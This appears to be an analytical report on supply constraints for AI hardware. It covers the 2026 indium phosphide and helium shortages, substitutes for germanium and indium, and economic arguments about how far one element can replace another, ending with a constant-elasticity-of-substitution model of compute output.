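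### The indium phosphide shortage of 2026

Laser makers could not keep up with demand in 2026. Lumentum, one of the two companies that make most of the world's fast data center lasers, was shipping over 30 percent less than its customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said that telecom companies used to order lasers by the hundred, while Nvidia and the cloud companies want hundreds of millions. In March Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and its main rival, Coherent, in deals that included access to their future output.

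Indium phosphide wafers were scarce too. Two companies, Japan's Sumitomo Electric and AXT, make almost 80 percent of them, and AXT needs Chinese export permits for these wafers, as it does for gallium arsenide. Mining Weekly's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, a Reuters story, reports that the price of a 6-inch wafer had risen 250 percent since the controls began, to $5,000. China had eased some of the controls by August, but Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, still found a severe shortage and buyers signing long contracts to secure supply.

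AXT's sales of indium phosphide more than quadrupled in a year, to $54 million in the third quarter. Semiconductor Today's *AXT's revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that the company's unfilled orders grew from just over $100 million to more than $500 million in the same quarter, and that it was rationing supply to all its customers. AXT plans to double capacity again in 2027.

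Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ. In April, the research firm LightCounting expected transceiver shortages to end by the close of 2026. In August, TrendForce reported that analysts expected the imbalance between indium phosphide supply and demand to last beyond 2027. AXT's rationing in November supports the later date, at least for wafers. At the end of that month, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained.

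### Short of wafers, not of indium

A 6-inch indium phosphide wafer costs $5,000, and buyers are paying mainly for scarce manufacturing capacity. The wafer contains about 45 grams of indium, worth $17 at 2025 prices, or about 0.3 percent of its price. If indium became ten times as expensive, the wafer would cost about 3 percent more.

Indium phosphide wafers contain a small share of the world's indium output. Global Semi Research puts the combined capacity of the three largest makers at about 1.3 million wafers a year, without giving their sizes. Most are smaller than 6 inches, but even if all were 6 inches, they would contain less than 60 tonnes of indium, about 5 percent of world output. Mining Weekly describes a new Chinese project that aims to make 40 tonnes of indium phosphide crystal a year, which would take under 3 percent of world indium output.

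China produces over 70 percent of newly refined indium but only about 10 percent of finished indium phosphide wafers, according to *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026). The 10 percent presumably leaves out wafers made at AXT's Chinese plants, so China's export controls reach well beyond the wafers that Chinese companies make.

Indium phosphide wafers are slow and difficult to make. The compound melts at 1,062°C, and phosphorus boils out of the melt, so manufacturers combine indium and phosphorus under high pressure. They then melt the compound again under a layer of liquid boron oxide, which keeps the phosphorus in, and slowly pull out a single crystal. The crystal is brittle and hard to grow wide. Other companies then grow the light-emitting layers, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics* reports that a far smaller share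 of the finished devices works than in silicon manufacturing. A new plant takes two to three years, and laser makers have to test a new supplier's wafers at length before they switch.

Larger wafers are the quickest way to raise output. A 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch one, and Coherent gets more than four times as many devices from it at less than half the cost per device. Larger wafers don't reduce the indium in each laser, so switching to them would make little sense if indium supply were limiting production.

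### Fibers without germanium

The IEA lists germanium in high-performance fiber among the materials with few substitutes. OFREMI sees little chance that doping with fluorine, phosphorus or alumina will succeed commercially, but it is wrong about fluorine, because manufacturers already sell fiber with a germanium-free core. They leave the silica core pure and add fluorine to the cladding, which lowers its refractive index. The core still has a higher index than the cladding, so the light stays inside it.

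These fibers lose less light than ordinary ones because germanium atoms scatter a little of it. A pure silica core can reduce the loss from about 0.20 to 0.15 decibels per kilometer, which leaves about three times as much light after 100 kilometers. Sumitomo and Corning sell such fiber mainly for undersea cables, whose owners will pay more for fiber that needs fewer amplifiers. It costs more because the cladding makes up over 99 percent of the glass and most of it needs fluorine, and because a pure silica core is harder to draw into fiber. A builder with time to convert factories would not need germanium, though the IEA is right that fiber makers could not quickly replace it at the same price.

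Hollow-core fiber avoids germanium in another way, by sending light through air inside a ring of very thin silica tubes. The light travels nearly 50 percent faster than in glass, and the best examples now lose less light than any solid fiber. Microsoft has installed some between data centers. It is still expensive, and factories make only a small amount, so it is not yet a practical way to save germanium.

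### Using less indium phosphide

For links shorter than about 100 meters, gallium arsenide lasers are a proven alternative. They emit at around 850 nanometers, where fiber absorbs more light, but this hardly matters over such short distances. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Lumentum bets on the future of data centers*, Lumentum's range includes a 1,600-gigabit design for multimode fiber, the kind that these lasers normally use. Its core is about 50 micrometers wide, with 31 times the area of an ordinary core, and usually contains a higher proportion of germanium. At 4 percent germanium dioxide, a kilometer holds 120 milligrams of germanium instead of 4 milligrams. Replacing the indium in a link this way therefore uses more gallium and germanium.

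Short copper cables need no laser or fiber, and Liu reported in March that Nvidia plans to keep combining them with optics. But as data rates rise, copper is likely to serve fewer links unless designers pack accelerators more tightly.

Several lanes can also share the light of one laser. Nvidia says its newest optical switches, which place the optics beside the switch chip, need a quarter as many lasers. The saving in indium phosphide is smaller because a shared laser must be more powerful and has a larger chip. If the chip measures 0.3 by 1.5 millimeters and serves four lanes, it uses 0.11 square millimeters per lane, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary laser. Using germanium detectors as well would cut the total area of indium phosphide per lane by almost 60 percent, from 0.27 to 0.11 square millimeters. Tom's Hardware points out that these powerful lasers are harder to make, so the design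 may ease the wafer shortage but worsen the shortage of laser factories.

Some companies make 1,310-nanometer lasers from microscopic islands of indium arsenide on a gallium arsenide wafer. These lasers need almost no indium, and gallium arsenide wafers are larger and easier to produce than indium phosphide wafers, but sales are small so far.

### Outbidding the older uses

Optical companies could easily buy indium from display makers, who use most of the world's supply in transparent, conductive coatings of indium tin oxide. A coating 150 nanometers thick contains about 0.8 grams of indium per square meter, enough for about thirty transceivers. One percent of the world's indium would be enough for 440 million transceivers, seven times the number forecast for a year. Each transceiver contains about a cent's worth of indium and sells for hundreds of dollars. Display makers have alternatives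 such as antimony tin oxide and silver nanowires, although none has yet displaced indium tin oxide.

Germanium is harder to bid away from other users, because fiber is already its largest use and the other buyers value it highly. A germanium infrared lens 5 centimeters wide and half a centimeter thick contains about 50 grams, as much as fiber makers may use in 180 kilometers of fiber. Armies buy many of these lenses for night vision and are unlikely to stop because the price rises. Some can switch to chalcogenide glasses, which also transmit infrared, though many of these contain some germanium too.

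Plastics makers reduced their use of germanium more easily, because antimony or titanium compounds can replace the germanium dioxide they use as a catalyst for clear bottles. OFREMI put this use at 22 percent of germanium demand in 2019, while S&P Global puts it at about 6 percent in 2025. The estimates use different methods, but one would expect a fall of that size after years of rising prices.

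Data center builders can afford higher germanium prices than most buyers. Introl's *The Germanium Chokepoint*, a vendor's blog post, gives a price of $8,597 per kilogram in February 2026. At that price, even 570 kg of germanium would cost less than $5 million, for a cluster costing tens of billions. The price would affect ordinary telephone and internet companies more, because bare fiber has usually sold for a few dollars per kilometer, and the 0.28 grams of germanium in each kilometer would now cost $2.40.

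## The helium shortage of 2026

In March 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium supply. Chip factories depend on the gas at many steps and have no good replacement for it at the most important one, so the shortage was a test of how well chipmaking copes with the loss of an element. Chip production kept growing in the months that followed. Helium does not become part of the chip, unlike the metals in an accelerator, and factories usually vent it into the air after use.

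### What chip factories do with helium

The most important use is in etching, which removes material from a wafer to form the parts of its transistors. An etching machine holds the wafer in a near-vacuum and bombards it with plasma, an electrically charged gas. If the plasma delivers a kilowatt of heat, a standard 300 mm wafer weighing about 128 grams would warm by about 11°C every second without cooling. The wafer rests on a cooled plate, but the two surfaces touch at only scattered points, and a vacuum between them would carry almost no heat. The machine therefore feeds helium into the gap to carry heat from the wafer to the plate.

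The shape of an etched feature depends on temperature. Mike Corbett of Linx Consulting says in Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* that a single wafer may be etched hundreds of times, and that the temperature has to be the same from one wafer to the next.

Helium atoms are light and fast, so they move heat quickly. At ordinary pressure, helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and eight times as well as argon, though the advantage is smaller at the low pressure behind a wafer. Helium is also inert, so the little that escapes around the wafer's edge does not disturb the etching. Hydrogen conducts heat even better, but it is flammable and reacts with the wafer in a plasma. A factory that used argon or nitrogen instead would probably have to run its machines more gently and process fewer wafers per hour.

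Helium is easier to replace in its other uses. It carries chemical vapors into machines that grow thin films, but nitrogen or argon can often do this after some changes to the process. Technicians also find leaks in vacuum equipment by spraying helium around the outside of a chamber while a detector samples the gas inside. Helium slips through tiny gaps, and air contains only about 5 parts per million of it, so even a trace inside the chamber reveals a leak. Hydrogen diluted with nitrogen works for many of these tests.

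In the formula N = min(M_i / a_i), a_i for helium is the amount that a factory uses per computer, even though the computer contains none. Chipmakers are now the largest users of helium. If they take a quarter of world output, they use 47 million cubic meters a year. The silicon delivered in 2025 was enough for roughly 120 million standard wafers, which gives a rough estimate of 0.4 cubic meters per wafer, worth about $5. With 28 good A100 dies on a wafer, each die takes about 14 liters. Advanced chips go through more etching than most, so the true figure for an A100 is probably higher.

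### Why so much of it comes from Qatar

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in natural gas fields. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), the U.S. Geological Survey's yearly summary, puts world output in 2025 at 190 million cubic meters. The United States produced 81 million, Qatar 63 million, Russia 18 million and Algeria 11 million.

Qatar's natural gas contains well under 0.1 percent helium, but Qatar cools enormous quantities of the gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for shipping. Helium has the lowest boiling point of any substance, so it is still a gas when nearly everything else has condensed, and a plant can collect it cheaply. At the 2025 price of $12 per cubic meter, the helium that comes with a tonne of Qatari LNG is worth about $10, while the LNG sells for hundreds of dollars. Helium production therefore stops when LNG production does,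 whatever the price of helium.

Helium is also hard to transport. Suppliers cool it to a liquid at −269°C and ship it in insulated 11,000-gallon containers. Qatar's yearly output fills about 2,000 of these, about as many as the whole industry owns. According to The Oregon Group, an investment research firm, a container can hold helium for 35 to 48 days before the helium warms up and gas starts escaping through the relief valves.

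### From the closure of Hormuz to December

Days after the US and Israel first struck Iran, the country's Revolutionary Guards declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. Ships from Qatar have no other route to the ocean. Ras Laffan, the complex that produces Qatar's LNG and helium, shut down on March 2 after drone attacks, and missiles later that month damaged two of its LNG production lines. About 200 helium containers were stuck in the region.

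Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, estimated that the market's prewar surplus of about 15 percent would offset half of the 30 percent loss, leaving the world about 15 percent short. He expected the disruption to last at least two months beyond any reopening, because the containers would have to return to their usual routes.

Asian chipmakers were the most exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea, which makes most of the world's memory chips, also depends on Qatari helium, according to Scientific American.

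Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, reads the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble in the Middle East to last. The ban can't have removed much helium from the world market, because China produced only 3 million cubic meters in 2025, less than 2 percent of the world total. China's export controls on gallium matter far more. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

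By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The United States exported 38 million cubic meters in 2025, so even sending all of its exports to Qatar's former customers would not have made up for Qatar's 63 million. The change also replaced dependence on Qatar with dependence on the United States, which produces nearly two thirds of the helium from outside Qatar. Wang (2026) warned of this within weeks in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

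On October 23 the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes Assistant Secretary Audrey Robertson calling helium a possible "single point of failure." The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List* that the department left helium out of its 2023 assessment because that assessment covered only materials that end up in a product, and helium does not.

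Qatar's LNG exports recovered more slowly than hoped. In June, Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) cited a source who thought the undamaged lines could return to full output within a month. In September, Qatar told some LNG customers that their shipments would stay suspended into November and early December. Bloomberg's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reported in November that LNG cargoes were leaving Ras Laffan at about half the pre-war rate, while attacks on ships in the strait continued. Rahman's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) reported that exports for the month were on track for 3.3 million tonnes, the most since the war began.

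More LNG should mean more helium, but LNG figures do not show how much helium Qatar is recovering or shipping. In early November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still described about 30 percent of world supply as cut off. On December 5, Qatar's energy minister, Saad Al-Kaabi, said that the two damaged lines would restart in mid or late 2029. Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion* (2026) reports that the first of several new lines should start in the first half of 2027. Together, the new lines could eventually give Qatar more helium than it had before the war, if ships can get out.

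### The warnings and the forecasts

American chipmakers told the government in 2023 that a substantial disruption to helium supply would significantly affect chip production in the United States and worldwide, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to USGS Request for Comment on Helium Supply Risks*. In June 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips, according to Zafar's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026).

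Two groups of analysts disagreed early on. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research firm TechInsights at the end of March, predicted that the shortage would most likely be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. Hutcheson looked at nine earlier disasters in the industry's supply chain, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the twelve months after the disasters, chip sales and the number of chips sold both averaged slightly above their five-year moving averages. Nine cases are not many, and Hutcheson accepts that the small differences may be noise, but the cases are still good evidence that chipmakers usually find a way around a shortage.

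Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reached a similar view in April for different reasons. It argued that chipmakers could outbid other buyers, find other suppliers, draw on reserves and recycle. Oxford Economics was less confident about a long war, because a single missing input could stop a production line.

### What happened to chip output

Sales are a poor measure of chip output in 2026 because prices rose so much. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reports worldwide chip sales of $172.6 billion in September, almost two and a half times as much as a year earlier. A better measure is the area of blank silicon wafers delivered to chipmakers, which the trade association SEMI (2026) reports every quarter. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) has the latest figures.

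| Quarter | 2025 (million square inches) | 2026 (million square inches) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2,896 | 3,275 | +13.1% |
| April–June | 3,327 | 3,573 | +7.4% |
| July–September | 3,313 | 3,756 | +13.4% |

The first quarter was mostly before the shortage and serves as a baseline. Year-over-year growth slowed in the second quarter, when chipmakers would have begun to use up the helium already at sea, but the shortage probably didn't cause the slowdown. Shipments had jumped 15 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, so growth was measured against a higher base, and they still rose 9 percent between the same quarters of 2026. In the third quarter, the fifth to seventh months of the shortage, growth returned to its earlier rate.

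Deliveries of blank wafers are only an indirect measure of chip production, because a chipmaker short of helium could have stored the wafers instead of using them. But it would probably not have kept ordering more for six months, or expanded. SEMI found that spending on chipmaking equipment in the third quarter was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. By November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had not heard of any company closing a plant for lack of helium.

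The totals could hide some lost output. Demand for AI chips was so strong that factories might have raised output faster with unlimited helium, and the wafer figures include every kind of chip, so a loss at a few factories would barely change them. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted its allocation. Even so, Hutcheson and Oxford Economics were right about the first seven months, when the world lost almost a third of its helium supply with no visible fall in chip output.

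### Why the factories kept running

Priority and price probably helped most. Gas suppliers may favor critical uses in a shortage, and chipmakers and hospitals usually come first. If chipmakers use a quarter of the world's helium and lost none of it, a 15 percent shortage would require everyone else to cut back by a fifth. Some of those cuts are easy. Lifting gas, including the helium in party balloons, accounts for 17 percent of American helium use, and welders can switch to argon. Cutting back is harder for laboratories and makers of MRI scanners, because no other coolant reaches the lowest temperatures they need.

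Chipmakers can also pay far more for helium than they do now. Corbett puts helium at less than 1 percent of the cost of a processed wafer, so they would have no reason to stop production if its price doubled. If helium costs $5 per wafer, a tenfold price increase would add only $45 per wafer, and wafers of advanced chips sell for more than $10,000 each.

This protection depends on other users having helium to give up. Selim, in *IDTechEx Looks at Why Sustainable Helium Use is Needed*, forecasts that chipmakers' demand will grow more than fivefold by 2035. If chipmakers use a quarter of the world's helium today, they would then need more than the world's entire present output. At that level of output, they could not get enough even by outbidding every other buyer.

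Helium stocks covered the first weeks of the shortage. Before the pandemic, factories kept only a few days' supply, but many have since built up reserves, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said in March that it had enough inventory and a range of suppliers. Helium is harder to store long-term than a metal. Liquid helium warms up within weeks, and compressed helium can leak at up to 1 percent a month, or 11 percent a year. Compressed helium is also bulky. One month's supply for the world's chipmakers, at 200 times atmospheric pressure, would need about 20,000 cubic meters of tanks, while a year's gallium for data centers would fit in 15 cubic meters. The United States once kept a national reserve underground in Texas, but it finished selling the system to the gas company Messer in 2024.

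Oxford Economics counted recycling among chipmakers' defenses, but Corbett says chip factories do not recycle helium. Goodin says closed-loop systems are becoming more common in the United States, but large users seldom recycle. Most factories were built when helium was cheap enough to throw away. To recover it, they would need to run pipes from hundreds of machines and install equipment to remove the etching gases mixed with the helium. If chipmakers recovered 80 percent of their helium, they would save about 38 million cubic meters a year, more than Kornbluth's estimate of the net shortage.

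Other gases helped least. Neon is as inert as helium and conducts heat better than argon, but its supply is too small. The world produces only 0.8 million cubic meters of it a year, a sixtieth of the volume of helium that chipmakers may use. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, but that is hard to believe because it would make the world's yearly neon output worth about $96 billion.

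Switching to another gas also takes time. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2014) warned that key materials typically have no "drop-in" replacements, and that changing one can force changes in other materials, processes or machines. Even helium from a new supplier can need months of testing.

### Elements that a factory throws away

Metals stay in worn-out computers, and even in a landfill the copper and palladium are usually more concentrated than in ordinary rock. Vented helium mixes with the whole atmosphere, so a plant would have to process at least 230 tonnes of air to recover one cubic meter of it.

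Chipmaking also uses up neon, krypton and xenon, mainly in lasers and etching, but producers extract these gases from air, so a factory that vents neon returns it to its source. Producers could extract helium from air too, and the atmosphere holds about 500 times as much as all known underground resources. Nobody does this on a large scale because natural gas contains helium at far higher concentrations.

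Helium is so light that some of it escapes from the top of the atmosphere into space, but an atom stays in the air for a million years or more on average. For a builder working on a shorter timescale, this loss matters much less than the dilution of helium in the air.

The known underground helium resources, about 40 billion cubic meters, would last around 210 years at the present rate of production. If chipmakers had all of it and used 0.4 cubic meters per wafer, they could make about 100 billion wafers without recycling, or 500 billion with 80 percent recovery.

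## How far one element can replace another

In *The Age of Substitutability* (1976), H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg argued that practically inexhaustible materials could replace scarce ones in nearly all uses, as long as energy was plentiful. If they were right, a shortage of one element would not limit computing for long. The geologist Brian Skinner was less hopeful because of how scarce metals occur in ordinary rock.

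### The case for common materials

Fuel, sand, stone and iron, which are all common, make up most of the mass that industry takes from the ground. Goeller and Weinberg reviewed the uses of scarcer materials and judged that plentiful ones could replace them in almost every case. They thought people could live nearly as well as before on glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminum and magnesium. They estimated that working the inexhaustible ores of the common metals would at most about double the energy needed per tonne.

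"The Age of Substitutability" lists three exceptions to substitution: phosphorus, which living things need and no other element can replace; several trace elements that crops need in small amounts; and fossil fuels, which would run out and leave people to get their energy from nuclear reactors or the sun.

Mercury is a good example of substitution. Chlorine plants, thermometers and batteries now mostly work without it, and recorded mine production has fallen by more than 80 percent since the early 1970s. Governments and companies gave it up because it is poisonous, not because it ran out, but replacements were available.

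Replacing one element with another could greatly reduce computing even if it barely lowered living standards. Intel wired its processors with aluminum until about 2001. A chipmaker today could go back from copper to aluminum, but its chips would be slower and waste more power.

*On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, by Ayres, argues that much of the optimism about substitution exists because economists find it easier to assume that engineers can overcome every barrier. Ayres thinks both this view and the opposite extreme conflict with the evidence and, in places, with physics.

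### The mineralogical barrier

Nine elements make up 99 percent of the Earth's crust. Most of the others are so dilute in ordinary rock that they seldom form their own minerals. *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979) explains that when a mineral crystallizes, an atom of a scarce element can replace a common atom of similar size and charge. Lead, for example, replaces potassium in mica and feldspar, and some rocks with 20 times the average concentration of lead contain no lead mineral. As a rough rule, an element has to reach about 0.1 percent of the rock before it forms separate minerals.

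Miners depend on metals forming separate minerals. In a typical copper ore, the copper is in grains of a sulfide mineral. A plant grinds the rock, separates the grains and smelts only those, about 3 kg of concentrate for each kilogram of copper. In ordinary rock, much of the copper is scattered as single atoms inside a dark mica called biotite. Grinding can't separate single atoms, so a plant would have to break down the mica chemically. Even if the rock contained 0.1 percent copper, the plant would have to break down over 300 kg of mica for each kilogram of copper.

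Nobody was producing copper this way, so Skinner estimated the energy from studies of extracting aluminum from clay, a similar mineral. These are the results in megajoules per kilogram of copper:

| Copper in the rock | Sulfide ore | Copper inside mica |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 123 | 852 |
| 0.1% | 584 | 5,680 |
| 0.01% | 5,430 | 56,400 |

Sulfide ores contain at least about 0.1 percent copper, and large bodies of ordinary rock contain less than that. Once the sulfides were used up, the energy needed to extract a kilogram of copper might therefore rise about a hundredfold, from 584 megajoules to 56,400. Skinner called this jump the mineralogical barrier. The blog post *the mineralogical barrier in space* mentions more recent estimates of a hundredfold to thousandfold increase. Skinner expected a barrier for every metal that makes up less than 0.01 percent of the crust, including copper, tin,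 gallium, germanium, indium, hafnium and palladium.

Extending Skinner's estimate to average upper-crust rock, which contains 28 grams of copper per tonne, implies that extracting a kilogram of copper would take about 200,000 megajoules. At that rate, extracting the 39 million tonnes of copper in a terawatt of data centers would take as much energy as the whole world uses in about thirteen years. Extracting the same amount from a 0.7 percent sulfide ore would take as much as the world uses in three days.

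For wiring, though, these figures support Goeller and Weinberg, because aluminum is abundant in clay and has no such barrier. By the same accounting, making 0.49 kg of aluminum from clay, enough to replace a kilogram of copper conductor, would take about 125 megajoules, almost the same as producing the copper from today's ore. The barrier is a serious problem only for scarce metals that no common metal can replace.

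A builder might still get copper as a by-product. Gallium almost never forms minerals of its own, yet refiners recover it from bauxite. Someone who dissolved ordinary rock for its aluminum, iron and magnesium could collect copper too. Skinner's estimate attributes all the energy to the copper.

The barrier also comes more from present methods than from physics. The least work needed to separate a mole of atoms from a dilute mixture is RT ln(1/x), where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and x is the fraction of atoms that are the wanted kind. For copper in average rock, this is about half a megajoule per kilogram. Breaking the copper's chemical bonds would take more, but the total is tiny compared with 200,000 megajoules, most of which goes into breaking down mica to reach a few copper atoms.

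Skinner expected the rich deposits of many metals to run out within a century. Copper will probably last longer. Skinner estimated that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of a scarce metal in the crust is in ore minerals, which for copper is roughly 5 to 54 billion tonnes. At the 2025 rate of mining, that much copper would last 230 to 2,300 years, although much of it may be too deep to reach.

### Substitutes for 62 metals

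Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *On the materials basis of modern society*, looked for the best substitute for each of 62 metals and metalloids in each of its major uses. These uses, usually three to five per element, together made up at least 80 percent of the element's consumption in 2008. For each use, they searched the technical literature, interviewed materials scientists and product designers, and rated how well the best substitute performs.

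An exemplary substitute scores 12.5, a good one 37.5, an adequate one 62.5 and a poor one 87.5, so a high score is bad. Tungsten shows how this works. Half of it goes into hard carbides for cutting and drilling, where boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Another 32 percent goes into steels, heat-resistant alloys, lamp filaments and similar products, where molybdenum or its alloys with nickel are good ones. The remaining 18 percent is too varied to rate. Weighting the rated uses by their size gives

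(50 × 62.5 + 32 × 37.5) / 82 = 53

on a scale where 100 means that no major use has even an adequate substitute.

None of the 62 elements that Graedel and colleagues assessed had exemplary substitutes in all its major uses. A dozen had inadequate substitutes, or apparently none, for their major uses. Aluminum and zinc were fairly replaceable, but copper, chromium, manganese and lead had no good substitutes in their major uses. Rhodium, rhenium and several rare earths were among the hardest to replace. Graedel and colleagues concluded that higher prices often cannot produce a substitute, because no available material performs well enough.

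That is strong evidence against easy substitution, at least in the short run, but weaker evidence about computing, because the ratings weight an element's uses by mass and chips often account for very little of the total. Hafnium's score, for example, depends mainly on how hard it is to replace in engine alloys, not in transistors. Graedel and colleagues suggest combining the ratings with what users are willing to pay, to see which uses would end first.

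The ratings also leave out most redesigns. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* distinguishes swapping one element for another from replacing a whole compound in a device. Raising a data center's voltage to 800 volts saves copper without replacing it with another element, so a table of substitutes would list aluminum but not the higher voltage. A substitute rated "poor" may also be good enough for a builder with no alternative.

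In other ways the ratings may be too optimistic, because a good substitute can itself be scarce. The best replacement for a rare earth or a platinum-group metal is usually another metal from the same group, with the same supply risk. *A self-reliance framework* gives the example of a transistor that uses platinum diselenide instead of indium oxide, although the world produces much less platinum than indium. Thin films need little of either, but the example shows how easily a designer can replace one scarce metal with a scarcer one. *Mining of primary raw materials as the critical foundation of ‘sustainable’ metals* similarly notes that an alloy with a lower overall risk score may still contain an element that later runs short.

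### The cobalt crisis of 1978

In May 1978, rebels invaded Shaba, the mining province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Zaire produced about half of the world's cobalt. The fighting in the mining towns lasted only weeks, but buyers panicked. The producers' price rose from under $7 a pound to $25 by early 1979, and some dealers charged more than $40.

The best permanent magnets of the time contained cobalt. Loudspeaker makers could switch quickly to ferrite, a ceramic made mainly of iron oxide, but ferrite magnets are weaker, so the speakers needed bigger ones. Meanwhile, according to The Conversation, scientists at General Motors and elsewhere looked for a strong magnet without cobalt. In 1983, General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals announced magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, which were stronger than any earlier magnets.

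The new magnets successfully replaced cobalt, but they came too late for the crisis. Cobalt prices had already fallen by 1983 because of a recession, new supplies and the simpler replacements. The magnets also shifted the dependence to neodymium, a rare earth that now comes mostly from Chinese refineries. Data centers use these magnets in hard drives. Cobalt became important again decades later in lithium batteries.

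Graedel and colleagues compare the cobalt shortage with a later shortage of rhenium, a metal used in jet engines and gas turbines. General Electric responded by developing alloys with little or no rhenium, even though rhenium has one of the worst scores in the ratings. In both cases engineers developed a different material instead of swapping one element for another. Graedel and colleagues doubt that this happens routinely, and two successes are too few to establish that it does.

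### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon believed that people would always find ways around a shortage, so raw materials would become cheaper over time. In 1980 he offered to bet on it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of September 29. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

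The world's population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07 because the basket had lost almost 58 percent of its value.

Simon was partly lucky with the dates. Litowitz and colleagues cite the investor Jeremy Grantham, who found that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. Economists who reran the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won about 60 percent of the time. Some of the price falls in the 1980s also had causes other than ingenuity. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound partly because an international agreement that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985.

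Copper's price may be a poor guide to its physical supply. Copper cost about $1.02 a pound in September 1980, or $3.90 in 2025 dollars, and averaged $4.30 in 2025, so Ehrlich would have narrowly won a bet that its real price would rise. Yet mines produced about three times as much copper in 2025 as in 1980.

Litowitz and colleagues think the expansion of AI might produce the scarcity that Simon's opponents expected. They accept that people can find substitutes, but only with time, money and a physical alternative. A new generation of AI chips arrives about every two years, while a copper mine can take twenty years to open. This mismatch is real, and Simon's bet is little evidence against it, because a price change measured over ten years can hide several years of shortage. But even if prices rose enough for Ehrlich to win such a bet, AI companies wouldn't necessarily have to stop building.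 They could pay much more for copper and leave other buyers to find substitutes.

### When a fixed supply caps output

The formula N = min(M_i / a_i) allows no substitution at all. To describe the cases in between, economists often use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Groth (2015), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, applies it to consumption and environmental quality, but it also works for computing:

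Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the compute produced, R is the supply of a scarce element, and K stands for everything plentiful, such as machinery, energy and common materials. The weight a is between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The two inputs become perfect substitutes as ρ approaches 1. As ρ approaches minus infinity, σ approaches zero and the builder needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as in the formula for N.

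Suppose a is 0.9, and K, R and Y all start at 1. The builder then increases K a hundredfold but can't get any more of the scarce element.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is

1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1/1) = 9.2

Further increases in K add little output. As K grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.1 = 10, so the fixed supply of the element caps compute at ten times the starting level.

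With an elasticity of exactly 1, the function becomes K^0.9 × R^0.1, and output is

100^0.9 × 1^0.1 = 63

There is no cap, but the builder still needs some of the element. If R is zero, so is Y.

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and output is

(0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √1)² = 83

Without any of the element, output would still be 81. The table shows what happens with other amounts of the plentiful inputs.

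| Plentiful inputs (K) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |

The three cases look fairly similar when K has grown only tenfold, so data from ordinary times may not show whether there is a cap. That depends on how easily the builder can substitute when there is very little of the element for each computer, and real elasticities change as substitution proceeds. Replacing copper with aluminum gets harder as the builder moves from feeder cables to crowded racks. Replacing gallium in power supplies gets easier, because silicon can replace all of it once engineers have redesigned the converters.

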